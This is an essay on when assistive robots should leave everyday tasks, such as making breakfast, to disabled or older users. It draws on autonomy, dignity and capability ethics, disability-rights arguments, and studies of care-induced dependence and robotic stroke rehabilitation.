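# When an Assistive Robot Should Leave a Task to the Person Who Wants to Do It

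## What does it mean for an assistive robot to take over a task?

Assistive robots help disabled, ill or older people with everyday activities, either physically, such as by carrying a spoon to someone's mouth, or by prompting, such as by reminding someone of the next step in a recipe. Researchers build them to help people do things again that illness, injury or age has stopped them from doing. But a robot can also take over a task that a person can still do and wants to do herself.

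Suppose a woman with a tremor in her hands makes her own breakfast. She takes ten minutes to slice and toast bread, spread butter and jam, and pour the tea. Her robot could do it all in four. She is in no danger and nobody is waiting for the table. She knows the robot is faster, but she would rather make breakfast herself.

### The kinds of assistive robot

*Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023), a review of 87 papers, separates robots that help through physical interaction from robots that help through social interaction. The physical group includes feeding arms, which carry food from the plate to the mouth, and wheelchair-mounted arms, which the user directs to pick up a cup or open a door. It also includes mobile manipulators, which are arms on bases that drive themselves around. A mobile manipulator can fetch the butter from the fridge as well as spread it,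 and the breakfast robot would be one of these. Therapy robots are also in this group, but they guide a limb through exercises to help it recover, not to get a household task done. Robots that only prompt, by speaking, pointing or encouraging, belong to the social group and need no arm.

Researchers also distinguish activities of daily living from instrumental activities of daily living. The first are the basic care of one's own body, such as eating, dressing, washing and moving about. The second, such as cooking and housework, usually involve more steps. Nanavati and colleagues found that research concentrates on getting about, feeding and housework, while dressing, bathing and managing medicines get little attention relative to the number of people who need help with them.

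There are few good figures on how many of these robots work in ordinary homes. Nanavati and colleagues describe real-world deployment as increasing, but only about a dozen of the 87 papers they reviewed tested a complete system in its intended setting, and half involved no disabled participants. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 22 studies of how robots affect people's autonomy and feeling of control, still urged researchers to move from short laboratory tasks to long studies in real settings.

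### Three ways to take over

An assistive robot takes over when it does all or part of a task that the person wanted to do and could have done, alone or with less help. If a woman wakes up tired and is glad to find her toast made, the robot has helped her rather than taken over, because she did not want to make it herself. If she cannot open the jam jar, a robot that opens it has also helped her, unless she could have opened it once the robot loosened the lid.

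*Helping People Through Space and Time*, a survey of more than 200 papers, describes assistive robots as autonomous in their actions but subordinate in their goals. The user sets the goal, and the robot is free to choose how to serve it. Whether the robot succeeds then depends largely on how the goal is worded. A robot that makes a woman's breakfast in four minutes achieves the goal "breakfast on the table" but not the goal "she makes breakfast". The survey adds that the robot must defer to the user's independent actions as well as to her goal, and in the breakfast example this second requirement is the more important one.

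A robot most clearly takes over a task when it starts without being asked, as when a person comes into the kitchen to make toast and finds the bread already in the toaster. Some of this proactive help is welcome, but it removes the person's chance to say that she would do the task herself. Wilson (2022), in *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots*, describes a project to design a guide robot for visually impaired people, with visually impaired designers on the team. These designers rejected the idea that the robot should approach anyone who seemed to need guidance, and preferred to decide for themselves whether and when they wanted it.

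A robot can also do more than she asked. She asks it to open the jam, and it opens the jam and spreads it. Even a robot without arms can take over, by telling her what to do at every step. Wilson points out that constant, perfect instructions leave the user few choices. She would still do the physical work, but the robot would decide each step. His software architecture, Assist, grades its help in four levels taken from occupational therapy. If the woman loses her place halfway through breakfast, the robot could encourage her, hint at the next step without naming it, tell her to get the butter, or point to the butter. If a hint would have been enough, telling her to get the butter does part of the task for her.

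The robot may also take over because it works faster than she does. Suppose breakfast takes ten equal steps, which can be done in any order, and she and the robot each start the next remaining step whenever they are free. She needs a minute for a step and the robot needs 24 seconds. Breakfast is ready after three minutes, and she has done only three of the steps, although the robot broke no instruction and took nothing out of her hands. Asking permission would have prevented the surprise at the toaster, but it would not help here, because she may well have agreed to share the work and still need the robot to wait for her.

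None of this is an argument against help that people want. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, seven of the people interviewed, a majority, expected a home robot to make them freer, because they could do what they liked without waiting for an assistant, a nurse or a relative. One found it a strain to stay pleasant around helpers in the house and thought a robot would be easier to relax around. These are expectations, and people who live with a robot might report something else. Still, they fit the argument in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* that a robot could increase a person's autonomy if it helped only when she needed and wanted it to. But too little help can leave a person unable to finish the task, as Wilson notes, and that does not make her more independent either.

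### Her autonomy and the robot's

The word "autonomy" is confusing in this field because it can describe either the person or the machine, and for the person it has at least two meanings. Decisional autonomy is deciding for oneself what happens, when and how, no matter who carries it out. Executional autonomy is carrying out one's decisions oneself.

The distinction goes back to Bart Collopy, who wrote about the ethics of long-term care. In 1988, according to *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes*, he distinguished five dimensions of autonomy (delegated, decisional, executional, direct and authentic), of which nursing-home research has mainly taken up the decisional and the executional. Maitland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, shows why care ethicists found the distinction useful. Hospital ethics typically deals with a patient who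 chooses a treatment, which staff then carry out. A frail person who lives at home or in a care home may have a clear mind but lack what Collopy called "executional capacity". She knows what she wants but is physically unable to do it, and she faces this problem at every meal.

Suppose the robot asks the woman what she would like for breakfast and when, and then makes exactly that. She seems to keep her decisional autonomy but loses her executional autonomy. Now suppose her son has set the robot to make porridge at seven, and it lets her stir. She carries out a little of the task but has decided none of it. In her own case, the two kinds of autonomy are harder to separate because one of her decisions is to make the breakfast herself. If the robot makes the toast she ordered, it follows her decision about what to eat but overrides her decision to make it.

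Care-home residents ask for both kinds of autonomy. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* quotes residents who want to decide what they eat and others who want to make their own beds. But a person can lose executional autonomy without losing the other kind. Andresen and Puggaard (2008), in *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, cite research in which people experienced autonomy while depending on help. They also cite the philosopher George Agich, who holds that dependence doesn't threaten autonomy as long as it fits the person's sense of self-worth and identity. A woman who could not hold a knife at all might direct the robot slice by slice and rightly think of the breakfast as hers.

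Robot autonomy, by contrast, is how far a robot senses, decides and acts without human input. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* describes a range of levels. At the low end, the woman steers the arm herself. Further up, the robot proposes to butter the toast and waits for her to agree. Further still, it announces that it is buttering the toast and carries on unless she objects. At the top, it just butters the toast. Carrying on unless she objects requires less talking, but users may feel that the robot is taking over their autonomy, and someone who speaks or moves slowly may not manage to object in time.

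Wilson sees a significant risk that more autonomy for the robot means less for the person, but the trade-off is not one for one. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, older adults discussed Stretch, a wheeled robot with a single arm. They wanted it to clean, recharge itself and fetch a bottle of water without step-by-step steering, but they also wanted to be able to overrule it. An arm that can find the bread by itself gives the woman more control over her morning if it waits for her to ask, and takes control away if it doesn't.

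### Feeling in control, and dignity

Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. It may not match how much of the action the person physically performs. If the robot steadies her wrist while she spreads the butter, engineers call this shared control because person and robot steer the same movement. When the knife goes where she meant it to go, she may well feel that she did it, even though the motors supplied much of the steadiness. If the robot pulls the knife towards a corner of the toast she had not chosen, she may lose that feeling while her hand is still on the handle. Glawe and colleagues treat it as an open question whether people need this feeling to experience their actions as in line with their own values.

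A similar gap exists for autonomy as a whole. *Could robots strengthen the sense of autonomy of older people* (Pirhonen, Melkas and colleagues, 2019) drew on 165 hours of observation and ten interviews in a Finnish assisted-living facility. Residents' sense of autonomy did not have to fall as far as their abilities did. Some used aids or chose more manageable tasks, and some focused on what they could still do if they wanted to. The facility had no care robots, so the paper's claims about robots are conjecture, but the last observation applies easily to the kitchen. On a bad morning the woman might let the robot make breakfast and lose little of her sense of autonomy, provided that she can take the task back the next day.

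Dignity is a person's standing as someone owed respect, and also her own sense of that standing. In *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care*, Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019) distinguish the dignity that everyone has equally and cannot lose from the degree to which a person's life realizes it, which depends on her own actions, how others treat her and the conditions she lives in. A robot that takes the knife from the woman does not change her moral standing, but it treats her as someone whose choice to use the knife does not count. On their account, robots ought to support people's agency and not block it, in roughly the sense that a clock ought to show the right time, and the people who make, sell and use the robots are responsible for this. So a robot that stood by while she struggled with the jam jar would also fail her.

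### Why a robot that only saves time will take over

A robot that can choose what to do has a planner, software that compares possible sequences of actions and selects the one with the best score. The objective is the quantity that the planner maximizes or minimizes. The breakfast robot's planner might minimize the number of minutes until the food is on the table.

A designer can add a penalty to the objective that lowers a plan's score whenever the robot does a step that the woman wants to do. The robot will still do her step if that saves enough time, and the penalty's weight sets how much is enough. With a small weight, the robot leaves the buttering to her only when that adds almost no time, and with a large one it waits the full ten minutes she takes. A constraint is a rule that the plan must satisfy, however much time breaking it would save. If the rule is "she spreads the butter",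 the planner rejects every plan in which the robot spreads it. Wilson's Assist handles users' preferences as constraints.

Without the penalty and the constraint, a planner that minimizes time chooses the four-minute plan over the ten-minute one every morning. Her wish doesn't affect the result because it isn't part of the objective. An objective that also counts human effort is, if anything, worse for her, because each slice she cuts counts against the plan, and the best plan is the one in which she does none of the work. An objective that rewards accuracy also favors the robot, since a tremor spills tea.

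Even if time were all that counted, a robot slower than its user would leave the task to her. But she would keep the task only because the robot was slow, and she could lose it after a software update that sped up the arm.

*Helping People Through Space and Time* describes an earlier scheme, by Jarrassé and colleagues, in which each partner tries to minimize a combination of task error and energy used. The scheme distinguishes assistance from education, in which the educator limits its own effort so that the partner will put in more. A robot will hold back in this way only if its designer has built it to do so.

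Designers have decent reasons to count time and effort. Nanavati and colleagues open their review with Tyler Schrenk, a disabled man who hoped that assistive robots would reduce the workload on families and perhaps give people like him more independence. If the woman's daughter no longer has to drive over before work, that is a real gain. But it is a mistake to minimize the woman's own effort too, as if she wanted to be rid of it. Time is also easy to measure, while Wilson wrote in 2022 that researchers still had to design metrics for a robot's effect on its user's autonomy.

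## Why does it matter morally who does the task?

Suppose the woman with the tremor tells her robot on Monday that she makes her own breakfast. On Tuesday she comes into the kitchen and finds that the robot has buttered the toast and poured the tea as well as she would have. Suppose too that she is no less able afterwards, leaving aside whether months of this would weaken her. She has her breakfast and has saved six minutes, and it is not obvious that anything has gone wrong.

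Suppose a man borrows his neighbor's bicycle without asking and returns it with the chain oiled and the tires pumped up. The neighbor is better off than before, but he still has a small complaint that isn't about harm. This suggests that a woman may also have a complaint when a robot does a task she wanted to do herself. Ethicists have offered several accounts of what that complaint might be, and which robots are objectionable depends on the account.

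### Her choice

The simplest account appeals to respect for autonomy. A competent adult has the right to decide matters that are mainly her own business, including who makes her breakfast. She decided to make it herself, but the robot made it instead, only to save time. The people who set the robot up to do this therefore wronged her, even though the toast was good.

The argument from autonomy works when a person wants to do a task herself, not only to have it done. Many chores are just a means to a result. Someone who washes his shirts by hand because the machine is broken will not mind if a friend fixes it. But someone doing a crossword wants to solve it herself, so a friend who fills in the last ten clues while she is out of the room has not helped her. An engineer might argue that a woman making her own toast only wants breakfast, and that a faster way of getting it would serve her just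 as well. That may be true, but the finished toast does not show whether she also wanted to make it.

Occupational therapists, who help people manage everyday activities after illness or injury, consider whether a client wants to do a task herself. *Autonomy and Dignity*, by Wilson, Lee and colleagues, describes a client who might learn to insert her own catheter. The therapist asks whether she wants to, whether she would be comfortable doing it in a public restroom, and whether she would like to be able to do it when her caregiver is away. The paper takes the same approach to robots that coach people through exercises. A robot that supplied every instruction could score perfectly on task completion, so Wilson and colleagues suggest that a better measure may be how much the user can do without prompting. That measure is also biased, because a woman who can exercise without prompts but prefers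 to have them would score lower.

Nadine Felber and colleagues argue in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* that autonomy is a poor guide to how care robots should behave. They point out that people invoke it both to support robots that help only when the user wants help and to oppose robots that refuse all other jobs until she has taken her medicine. This is hardly a defect, since a good principle should give different answers about robots that behave differently. Their more serious objection is that people with dementia are often not recognized as autonomous, because those around them treat their words and gestures as symptoms. A man with dementia who pushes the robot's spoon away is expressing a wish, but an argument about competent adults does not cover him. He seems to have some grounds for complaint if the robot keeps trying to feed him, though how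 far his wish should bind it is a further question.

### Her dignity

Dignity might fill that gap, if the word has a definite meaning. Amanda Sharkey's *Robots and Human Dignity* (2014) begins with doubts about whether it does. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity means no more than respect for persons and their autonomy, and that medicine could drop the word "without any loss of content". Campaigners for assisted dying and their opponents both appeal to dignity. People also believe that everyone has dignity, yet that cruel treatment can take it away.

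Sharkey deals with this as Laitinen and colleagues do, by separating the dignity that nobody can lose from the kinds that vary. Of the variable kinds, she thinks the one that matters most for care robots is what the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt calls dignity of identity, the dignity people attach to themselves as whole, autonomous persons with a history, a future and relationships. Injury, illness and old age can diminish it, and so can the way other people behave. In Sharkey's examples, a robot would damage it by moving a person without her permission, as if she were an object, or by dealing with her without knowing her name or preferences.

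By this argument, a robot could injure a woman's dignity of identity by making breakfast after she said she would do it. People's self-respect rests partly on their picture of who they are, which includes what they do. If she has made breakfast for fifty years, a robot that takes over makes her a bystander in her own kitchen, which can damage her self-respect.

A nurse who takes the knife from the woman's hand expresses an opinion of her, but a robot has no opinions, so it is doubtful that its behavior injures her. Sharkey concedes that the way a robot addresses an older person may hardly affect her sense of dignity, and that perhaps only people's behavior matters. In that case the woman could treat the toast as she would treat a lawn sprinkler that came on at the wrong moment. But people choose the robot's settings. If her son knew what she wanted and set it to start at seven anyway, his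 opinion of her is what hurts. If he left the factory setting alone, she may reasonably resent the manufacturer's assumption that someone like her wants everything done for her.

Felber and colleagues offer a more practical version based on social dignity, the part of a person's dignity that changes with how she and other people interact. It includes her self-respect and the respect that others show her. People learn to do some things in private, such as using the toilet, washing and dressing. Another person's presence during these tasks can feel humiliating, but using a robot is more like managing alone with a tool. Felber and colleagues therefore argue that robots should help with private tasks, while people should mostly go on helping with cooking, eating and hair care, because contact with other people is part of what makes us human.

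The wheelchair users in *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* wanted nearly the reverse. They valued a home robot for practical jobs but not for personal care, and one said he would not want its help in the bathroom. This does not quite refute the proposal, because Felber and colleagues make their claim about people who are not used to human help with personal care, and these participants were. The robot they tried also could not have handled a catheter, and Felber and colleagues concede that no robot can yet give the help they have in mind. A larger problem with using social dignity to decide when a robot should take over is that it mainly involves comparing the robot with a human helper. The woman with the tremor needs no helper at breakfast, and in her complaint she is comparing the robot with herself.

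### When she agrees and still feels diminished

Wilson and colleagues hold that a robot that simply does the task can reduce a person's autonomy and, through that, her dignity. If dignity suffered only in this way, Macklin would be right that the word adds nothing. To test Macklin's claim, we need a case where the person has exercised her autonomy and something is still wrong.

Suppose the woman agrees and tells the robot to make breakfast on weekdays. Her daughter worries about the kettle and has been driving over before work, and the woman would like to spare her the trip. Nobody has pressured her, and she can cancel just by saying so. But she feels like a patient every morning as she sits at the table while the arm moves about her kitchen.

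One could reply on Macklin's behalf that the woman's consent counts for less than it seems to, in which case autonomy already explains the problem. Robert Sparrow's *Robots in aged care* gives this reply some support. He accepts that one can argue for robot care where people have chosen it. But he warns that focusing on their choice may deprive them of social recognition, and that it fails to respect them if other people's design decisions shape the options. If the woman's robot can make either the whole breakfast or none of it, she has chosen between two options set by an engineer. A robot that would carry the kettle and leave the toast to her would have given her a better choice.

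Suppose her robot does offer that, and she still picks the full breakfast because she finds it tiresome to share the kitchen with a machine. The robot does what she asked, so nobody has wronged her, and Macklin's defender can say that only an unpleasant feeling remains. But unlike annoyance at cold toast, this feeling concerns her own worth. It gives the people around her a reason to act even though she consented, such as by asking her again in a month or finding out whether she would like to cook on Sundays. If they cared only about her autonomy, they could stop thinking about it once she had said yes.

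So dignity adds a little to autonomy, because it identifies a harm that remains even when the person consents. This does not entitle the robot to refuse the job for the sake of her dignity, which would be paternalistic and would also take a decision away from her. Slight evidence suggests that older people experience the loss of dignity and the loss of autonomy as different. *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company* (Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues, 2021) reports that people comparing companion robots worried about their skills, their control over their lives and several kinds of dignity. But the researchers may have introduced these distinctions when they sorted the answers.

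### Being able to do it

The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, focuses on what people are able to do and to be. It distinguishes capabilities, which are real opportunities, from functionings, which are what people do with them. Sharkey repeats an example that Nussbaum takes from Sen, in which a fasting person and a starving person both go without food, but the fasting person could eat.

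Robots can produce the same contrast. Two women eat toast that a robot made. One could have made it herself but chose not to, while the other found it already made. Only the first had the opportunity to make her own breakfast. If a decent life requires opportunities as well as good results, the robot took something from the second woman that a good breakfast does not replace. She is as skilled as before, but Nussbaum counts what a person can do in her actual situation, and she could not make the toast because the robot already had.

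It is harder to say how much this matters. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and holds that a life with dignity needs a threshold level of each. They include bodily health, practical reason (which includes planning one's own life), affiliation with others, play, and control over one's environment. Making breakfast is not on the list, and a robot that makes it supports bodily health, which includes being adequately nourished. Having the robot make one breakfast will not push anyone below a threshold. A robot that also made the bed, answered the mail and laid out her clothes might push her below the threshold for practical reason, because she would have so little left to plan. The capability argument therefore applies better to a household where the robot does everything than to a single task.

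Nussbaum's capabilities approach has an advantage over the argument from autonomy. Nussbaum distrusts satisfaction as a measure of how people are doing, because they adjust their preferences to what they think they can achieve and to what society tells them is suitable. A woman who has heard for years how slow she is may say that she doesn't mind the robot making breakfast. If we ask what she can actually do in her own kitchen, we may find a problem that we would miss by going only by her stated wish. But she may really not mind, and then a well-meaning relative could use Nussbaum's point to ignore her.

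The capability approach can also support the use of robots. My Spoon, a Japanese feeding robot, lets people with limited control of their arms feed themselves, which adds to what they can do. Sharkey's main criticism is that Nussbaum pays little attention to how people feel about the way they are treated, although humiliation is so common in accounts of bad care. The woman at the table who feels like a patient could cancel the robot tomorrow, so she has all the capabilities she had before, and a purely capability-based assessment would miss her unhappiness.

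### Doing things for other people, and doing things that are hard

Care ethics starts from relationships and the needs of particular people, and treats dependence as an ordinary part of life. In a similar spirit, Laitinen and colleagues argue that people need to contribute to the common good and have others value them for it, and that those who lose a job or a role often feel superfluous. For someone who seldom leaves the house, housework may be most of what she has to give. If a robot takes it over, she only receives help, and this can harm her relations with the people around her even if the robot saves everyone work.

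The woman's breakfast is a weak example because she makes it for herself. It is a better one if her daughter is at the table, since when the robot pours the daughter's tea, her mother doesn't do that for her.

The person's contribution has to be real. Laitinen and colleagues discuss Alice, a girl-like robot that asks older people for small favors, such as opening a window, so that they can be the ones helping. They call this a perceptive innovation but ask in what sense anyone has really been helpful. They prefer that people take part in such activities, because a robot on its own may deceive. A breakfast robot would have the same fault if it let the woman butter a slice of bread and then threw it away.

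A robot can also give people more ways to contribute. As Laitinen and colleagues note, a person who can use a robot to help herself can also use it to help others. The Norwegian wheelchair users suggested serving drinks and snacks to guests as one of the jobs for their robot, and someone who cannot lift a tray could still host that way.

Giving a task to a robot can also affect caregivers' relationships with the people they care for. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a comparative study of caregivers' views, participants viewed robots that supported autonomy or preserved dignity more favorably than those that seemed to replace human contact. They saw even checking vital signs as a chance to connect. A daughter who likes making her mother's breakfast may also lose something if a robot makes it, but her enjoyment does not give her a right to make it if her mother would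 rather not have her help.

Some achievements are also worth having partly because of the effort and skill they take. When a woman with a shaking hand spreads jam to the edge of her toast, she has achieved something, even though her daughter does the same without thinking. She would not have that achievement if someone else spread the jam for her.

Some efforts are valuable and others are not. A man who takes an hour to button his shirt may see it only as a lost hour. If effort were valuable regardless of what the person thought of it, his robot should leave him to do it himself. Disabled people have good reason to object to that conclusion.

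### The disability-rights objection

The disability-rights movement has long argued that independence means controlling one's own life, not doing everything with one's own hands. We consider a lawyer who is not disabled independent even if she can't bake or mend a boiler and pays other people to do both, because she decides what happens in her house. Disabled people are entitled to the same standard. A robot that acts on its user's command makes her more independent because more of what she decides gets done, so a designer who holds it back to make her "do it herself" reduces her independence.

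If this is right, much of what passes for encouragement is a mistake. The man spends an hour on his shirt that he could have spent at work or with friends, and nobody demands that hour of people with steady hands. Laitinen and colleagues describe the attitude behind this demand. People in Western cultures tend to define successful aging as activity and autonomy, so those who obviously depend on others may look like failures. They also report how residents of assisted living get around this. One woman who could not move about by herself kept her closets in order by telling a visiting friend where everything should go. On George Agich's view of dependence, described earlier, she is autonomous because she makes the decisions and carries them out with help. In principle, a robot could replace the friend, at least for arranging the closets.

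The 2025 interview study of people with physical disabilities provides some evidence for the objection. Linda Sørensen and colleagues had nine people in Norway, aged 27 to 78, try a humanoid robot called EVE in a hospital room arranged as an apartment. All of them used wheelchairs full time, eight because of a spinal cord injury and one because of muscular dystrophy. One had three hours of help a week, and the others had more than 30, including one who had help around the clock. EVE tidied up, lowered a blind and poured potato chips into a bowl, then brought each of them a drink in the way that suited them. One asked for a wineglass because she could hold it by the stem. For others, EVE had to keep hold of the drink until they had a grip. One man wanted to control even the moment of release, and said he would like EVE to let go only when he said "ok".

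When Sørensen and colleagues interviewed the nine participants about a week later, two counted the absence of a human caregiver as an advantage. One woman, who had assistance around the clock, found it a strain to stay pleasant around her helpers. Human help is not always warmer or better, since for her it came with a constant social duty. A robot would have relieved her of that duty. Others wanted a robot for times when no assistant was available, for example while an assistant was out driving the children to sports practice.

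The study has limits as evidence. The sample was small, and the researchers say it may have included people with a particular interest in robots. Participants believed EVE was acting by itself, but a hidden operator controlled it. Those who needed personal care said it could never wholly replace their caregivers. The most relevant limit here is that the jobs participants talked about most were fetching a drink and picking things up off the floor, and most of them could not pick up a dropped phone at all. So the study supports the claim that a robot on command can give people more control, but it has little bearing on tasks that a person can manage and wants to keep.

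The objection also depends on the robot acting on command. *Control Without Control* (2026) contrasts systems in which the user triggers each action with systems that act on her indirect cues, and examines how users can keep a sense of control when a robot decides for itself when and how to act. If the woman glances at the loaf and the robot starts slicing, she has not ordered anything, and the disability-rights argument does not support a robot that guesses badly. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) adds that a person who no longer depends on other people may come to depend on the robot instead, and that she should not need someone else's help to operate it. Supporters of the disability-rights view can accept both points. Everyone depends on machines, and these supporters ask that this one be reliable and follow the user's commands.

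There is a good reply to the objection, though it accepts most of it. People value doing some tasks for their own sake, and only the person can say which. The disability-rights argument refutes the idea that doing things by hand is better in itself, but it does not refute the woman's complaint about Tuesday's toast, because she never asked for it. If independence is control, it includes control over which jobs to hand over and which to keep. She wants her robot to leave the bread alone and the man wants his to do up every button, but both want a robot that follows their decision about who does the task.

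This is also why lists of suitable tasks are unreliable. Felber and colleagues leave toileting to robots and cooking mostly to people, but every item on the list will be wrong for someone. The therapist with the catheter did better by asking. Only the person can say whether a task should be left to her, though she can be mistaken. She may look forward to making breakfast again after a stay in the hospital and then find it miserable. If so, she is the one who should change the instruction. Other people can tell her what they have noticed, and they may be right about her mood, but it is still up to her whether making breakfast is worth the trouble.

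### A cost or a claim?

It is still unsettled how strong her complaint is. Her wish to make breakfast might be a reason against the robot taking over that a big enough benefit can outweigh. Or it might be a claim, which rules out certain benefits as reasons for taking over at all.

The difference matters when the benefits are small and repeated. If her wish to make breakfast counts the same as five minutes of saved time, a robot that saves six may make it for her every morning. After a year she has gained about 36 hours and has not made breakfast once. If her wish is a claim against other people's convenience, saved time is not the kind of thing that can outweigh it, whether the amount is six minutes or 36 hours.

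Nussbaum holds that people have a claim to each of the central capabilities, and that more of one can't make up for too little of another, because respect for dignity requires enough of all ten. Sharkey doubts that this can work for frail people, who may have to trade some of one capability for more of another. A robot that stops a woman with mild dementia from leaving the house limits her freedom of movement, but it may also be what lets her keep living at home. Nussbaum has since acknowledged, in discussing work by the philosophers Wolff and De-Shalit, that some capabilities may take priority when a person can gain one only by having less of another. Priority could go to a capability that opens up others, as mobility does, or to removing a disadvantage that spreads into the rest of life. Sharkey gives feelings of humiliation as an example of such a disadvantage.

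Wanting to do something oneself does not always give a person a claim to whatever help it takes. A care-home resident who wants to butter her own toast might need a robot beside her for half an hour while three other people wait for help. Laitinen and colleagues distinguish the duty not to block a person's agency, whose breach they call a violation, from the duty to support it, whose breach they call neglect. The robot can refrain from taking over for every resident at once, but half an hour of support for one resident uses up help that others need, so the staff will have to weigh residents' wishes against each other. It is therefore reasonable to treat the demand not to take over as a claim, and the demand for help in doing the task as something that often has to compete with other residents' needs.

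People can waive their own claims. On the morning of a hospital appointment, the woman may happily let the robot make the toast so she can have ten more minutes in bed. But her son or the manufacturer would violate her claim if they made that choice for her because they thought a quicker breakfast was better. On this view, a planner may weigh her wish to do the task against the time it takes if she has set the relative weights, or has at least understood and agreed to them.

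The decision is harder when the delay also affects someone else. If the woman's daughter cannot leave for work until breakfast is over, the extra six minutes delay her too, and she has claims of her own. The daughter should probably put up with one late morning, but if she might lose her job over it, her case is stronger than her mother's.

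## Does too much help make people less able?

The woman with the tremor had a complaint when the robot made her toast on Tuesday, even though it left her no less able to make it herself. Now suppose the robot makes her breakfast every morning for a year and then breaks down. If she finds that she can no longer spread butter, the robot has harmed her in a way that everyone would recognize, including people who saw nothing wrong with its making the toast on Tuesday.

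Over that year, her hands could get weaker and clumsier from disuse, as a leg gets thinner in a plaster cast. Or her hands could stay the same while she loses the habit of trying, or the belief that she can manage. Exercises might restore the strength in her hands, but she might still believe that she can't manage breakfast.

### A jigsaw puzzle in a nursing home

The best-known experiment on this subject is *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients*, which the physician Jerry Avorn and the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1982. They tested 72 nursing-home residents on a simple jigsaw puzzle. One group had four sessions in which someone helped them with the puzzle, a second had four sessions with only encouragement, and a third had no contact. At the end, the residents who had received help did worse at the puzzle than those who had no contact.

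We would expect people who practiced a puzzle to get better at it than people who watched someone else do it. But the helped residents also did worse than the no-contact group, who had no practice either. If help did harm only by replacing practice, the helped group should have done about as well as the no-contact group, or slightly better after four sessions of looking at the pieces. The result suggests that the residents learned something from being helped, perhaps that the puzzle was too hard for people like them.

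The help may have taught people only to expect more help. Someone who has had help with a puzzle four times may wait for it the fifth time. Her score would drop even though she could do the puzzle as well as ever, and telling her that nobody will help today might be enough to raise it again.

The trial was also small, with 72 people in three groups of about two dozen, so a few people having a bad day could shift a group's average. It also tested only one simple task, a jigsaw puzzle, which nobody's independence depends on. A woman who has buttered bread for fifty years may be harder to discourage in four sessions than someone doing an unfamiliar puzzle, though she would use a breakfast robot far more than four times.

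### What carers respond to

The psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues studied how ordinary care might produce this kind of helplessness. They started from the idea that people tend to repeat what gets a response. If carers respond when a resident waits for help but not when she helps herself, she may learn to wait. In *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*, Baltes, Burgess and Stewart had four observers spend an hour each morning for 11 days on one nursing-home ward. The observers recorded what the 48 residents did for themselves during morning care and what the six staff members did next.

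Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, observed 36 residents and 17 staff members over 23 days. They recorded 1,428 acts, 563 by residents and 865 by staff. The most common act by residents was looking after themselves, and the most common act by staff was supporting dependence. Even just after a resident had done something independently, the staff member's next act was more likely to support dependence than independence. If a woman had started to button her cardigan, for example, this pattern suggests that a staff member would be more likely to finish the buttons for her than to tell her she was doing well.

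A follow-up, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, replicated only part of this. Observers watched 40 residents for 14 days at a time, on three occasions three months apart. Dependent self-care again brought steady support from the people around the resident, but independent self-care brought no consistent response, neither interference nor encouragement. A robot that steps in too early and finishes the buttons resembles the staff in the first study. A robot that acts only on command resembles the people in the follow-up, because it helps when its user gives up and does nothing while she manages on her own.

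These studies recorded what carers did after each act, but did not show that residents' abilities fell as a result. One finding also fits the theory poorly, because residents kept doing things for themselves more than anything else, although staff did little to support it. Barton and colleagues inferred that something other than the staff kept this behavior going, perhaps satisfaction in the acts themselves.

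Carers still take over in some places. Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *THE SUPPORT OF AUTONOMY FOR NURSING HOME RESIDENTS WITH DEMENTIA*, made 1,815 structured observations of morning care for 55 residents on eight Dutch wards, and found that staff took over tasks regardless of what each resident could do. Bleijlevens, den Ouden and colleagues (2024), in *IMPACT OF A NURSING INTERVENTION ON PHYSICAL ACTIVITY AND INDEPENDENCE*, worked with four nursing homes where staff used to prepare residents' breakfast sandwiches for them, without offering a choice. The staff changed this routine dramatically, which suggests that it came more from habit than from residents' needs.

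Care in people's own homes may be different. In *Nurses' scope of practice and fundamental care in relation to older people*, observers followed nurses and other care staff on home visits and saw older people take some part in the activity in 87% of observations. The older people acted as equal partners in only 15%, so taking part could still mean doing rather little.

It is hard to learn from observation alone whether help makes people less able. The residents who get the most help are usually the ones who were already losing their abilities, so help and decline would go together even if help did no harm. In *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, nursing assistants in Hunan, China, described residents who had received extensive help for a long time and no longer had the confidence to do things alone. One older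 woman used to insist on sitting in a wheelchair instead of lying in bed, until she broke her leg and could not sit up. She got used to staying in bed and now refuses the wheelchair. Her carers' help may have made it easier to stay in bed, but she first stayed there because of the fracture.

*The distinctiveness of human aging II*, a 2026 article, treats it as demonstrated that living in a nursing home aggravates dependency. The help residents receive may not be the cause, because people who move into a home also lose their own kitchen, their neighbors and the choice of when to get up. To isolate the effect of help, researchers need to vary only the help. They can do this with therapy robots, which also measure how much help they give.

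### Slacking

In a stroke clinic, a robot can guide a weak arm through repeated reaching movements. *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* (Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of Pneu-WREX, an air-powered exoskeleton that attaches to the forearm with a cuff. The 11 participants had all had a stroke at least six months earlier and still had trouble moving one arm. They used that arm to steer a cursor on a screen, trying to keep it on a target that moved back and forth between two points 30 centimeters apart.

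The robot's software learned how much force each person needed. It increased the force for any part of the movement where the hand fell short of the target. The researchers compared a version that did only this with one that also let the force decay continuously while errors were small.

Both versions produced accurate movements. But without the decay, the robot's upward force grew until it carried nearly the whole weight of the arm, however mild the person's impairment. This happened even though the researchers had told everyone to follow the target actively throughout. When the force decayed, the robot's support settled at a level that matched the person's impairment, and the less impaired people lifted more of their arm's weight themselves. Their errors were slightly larger, but still under two centimeters.

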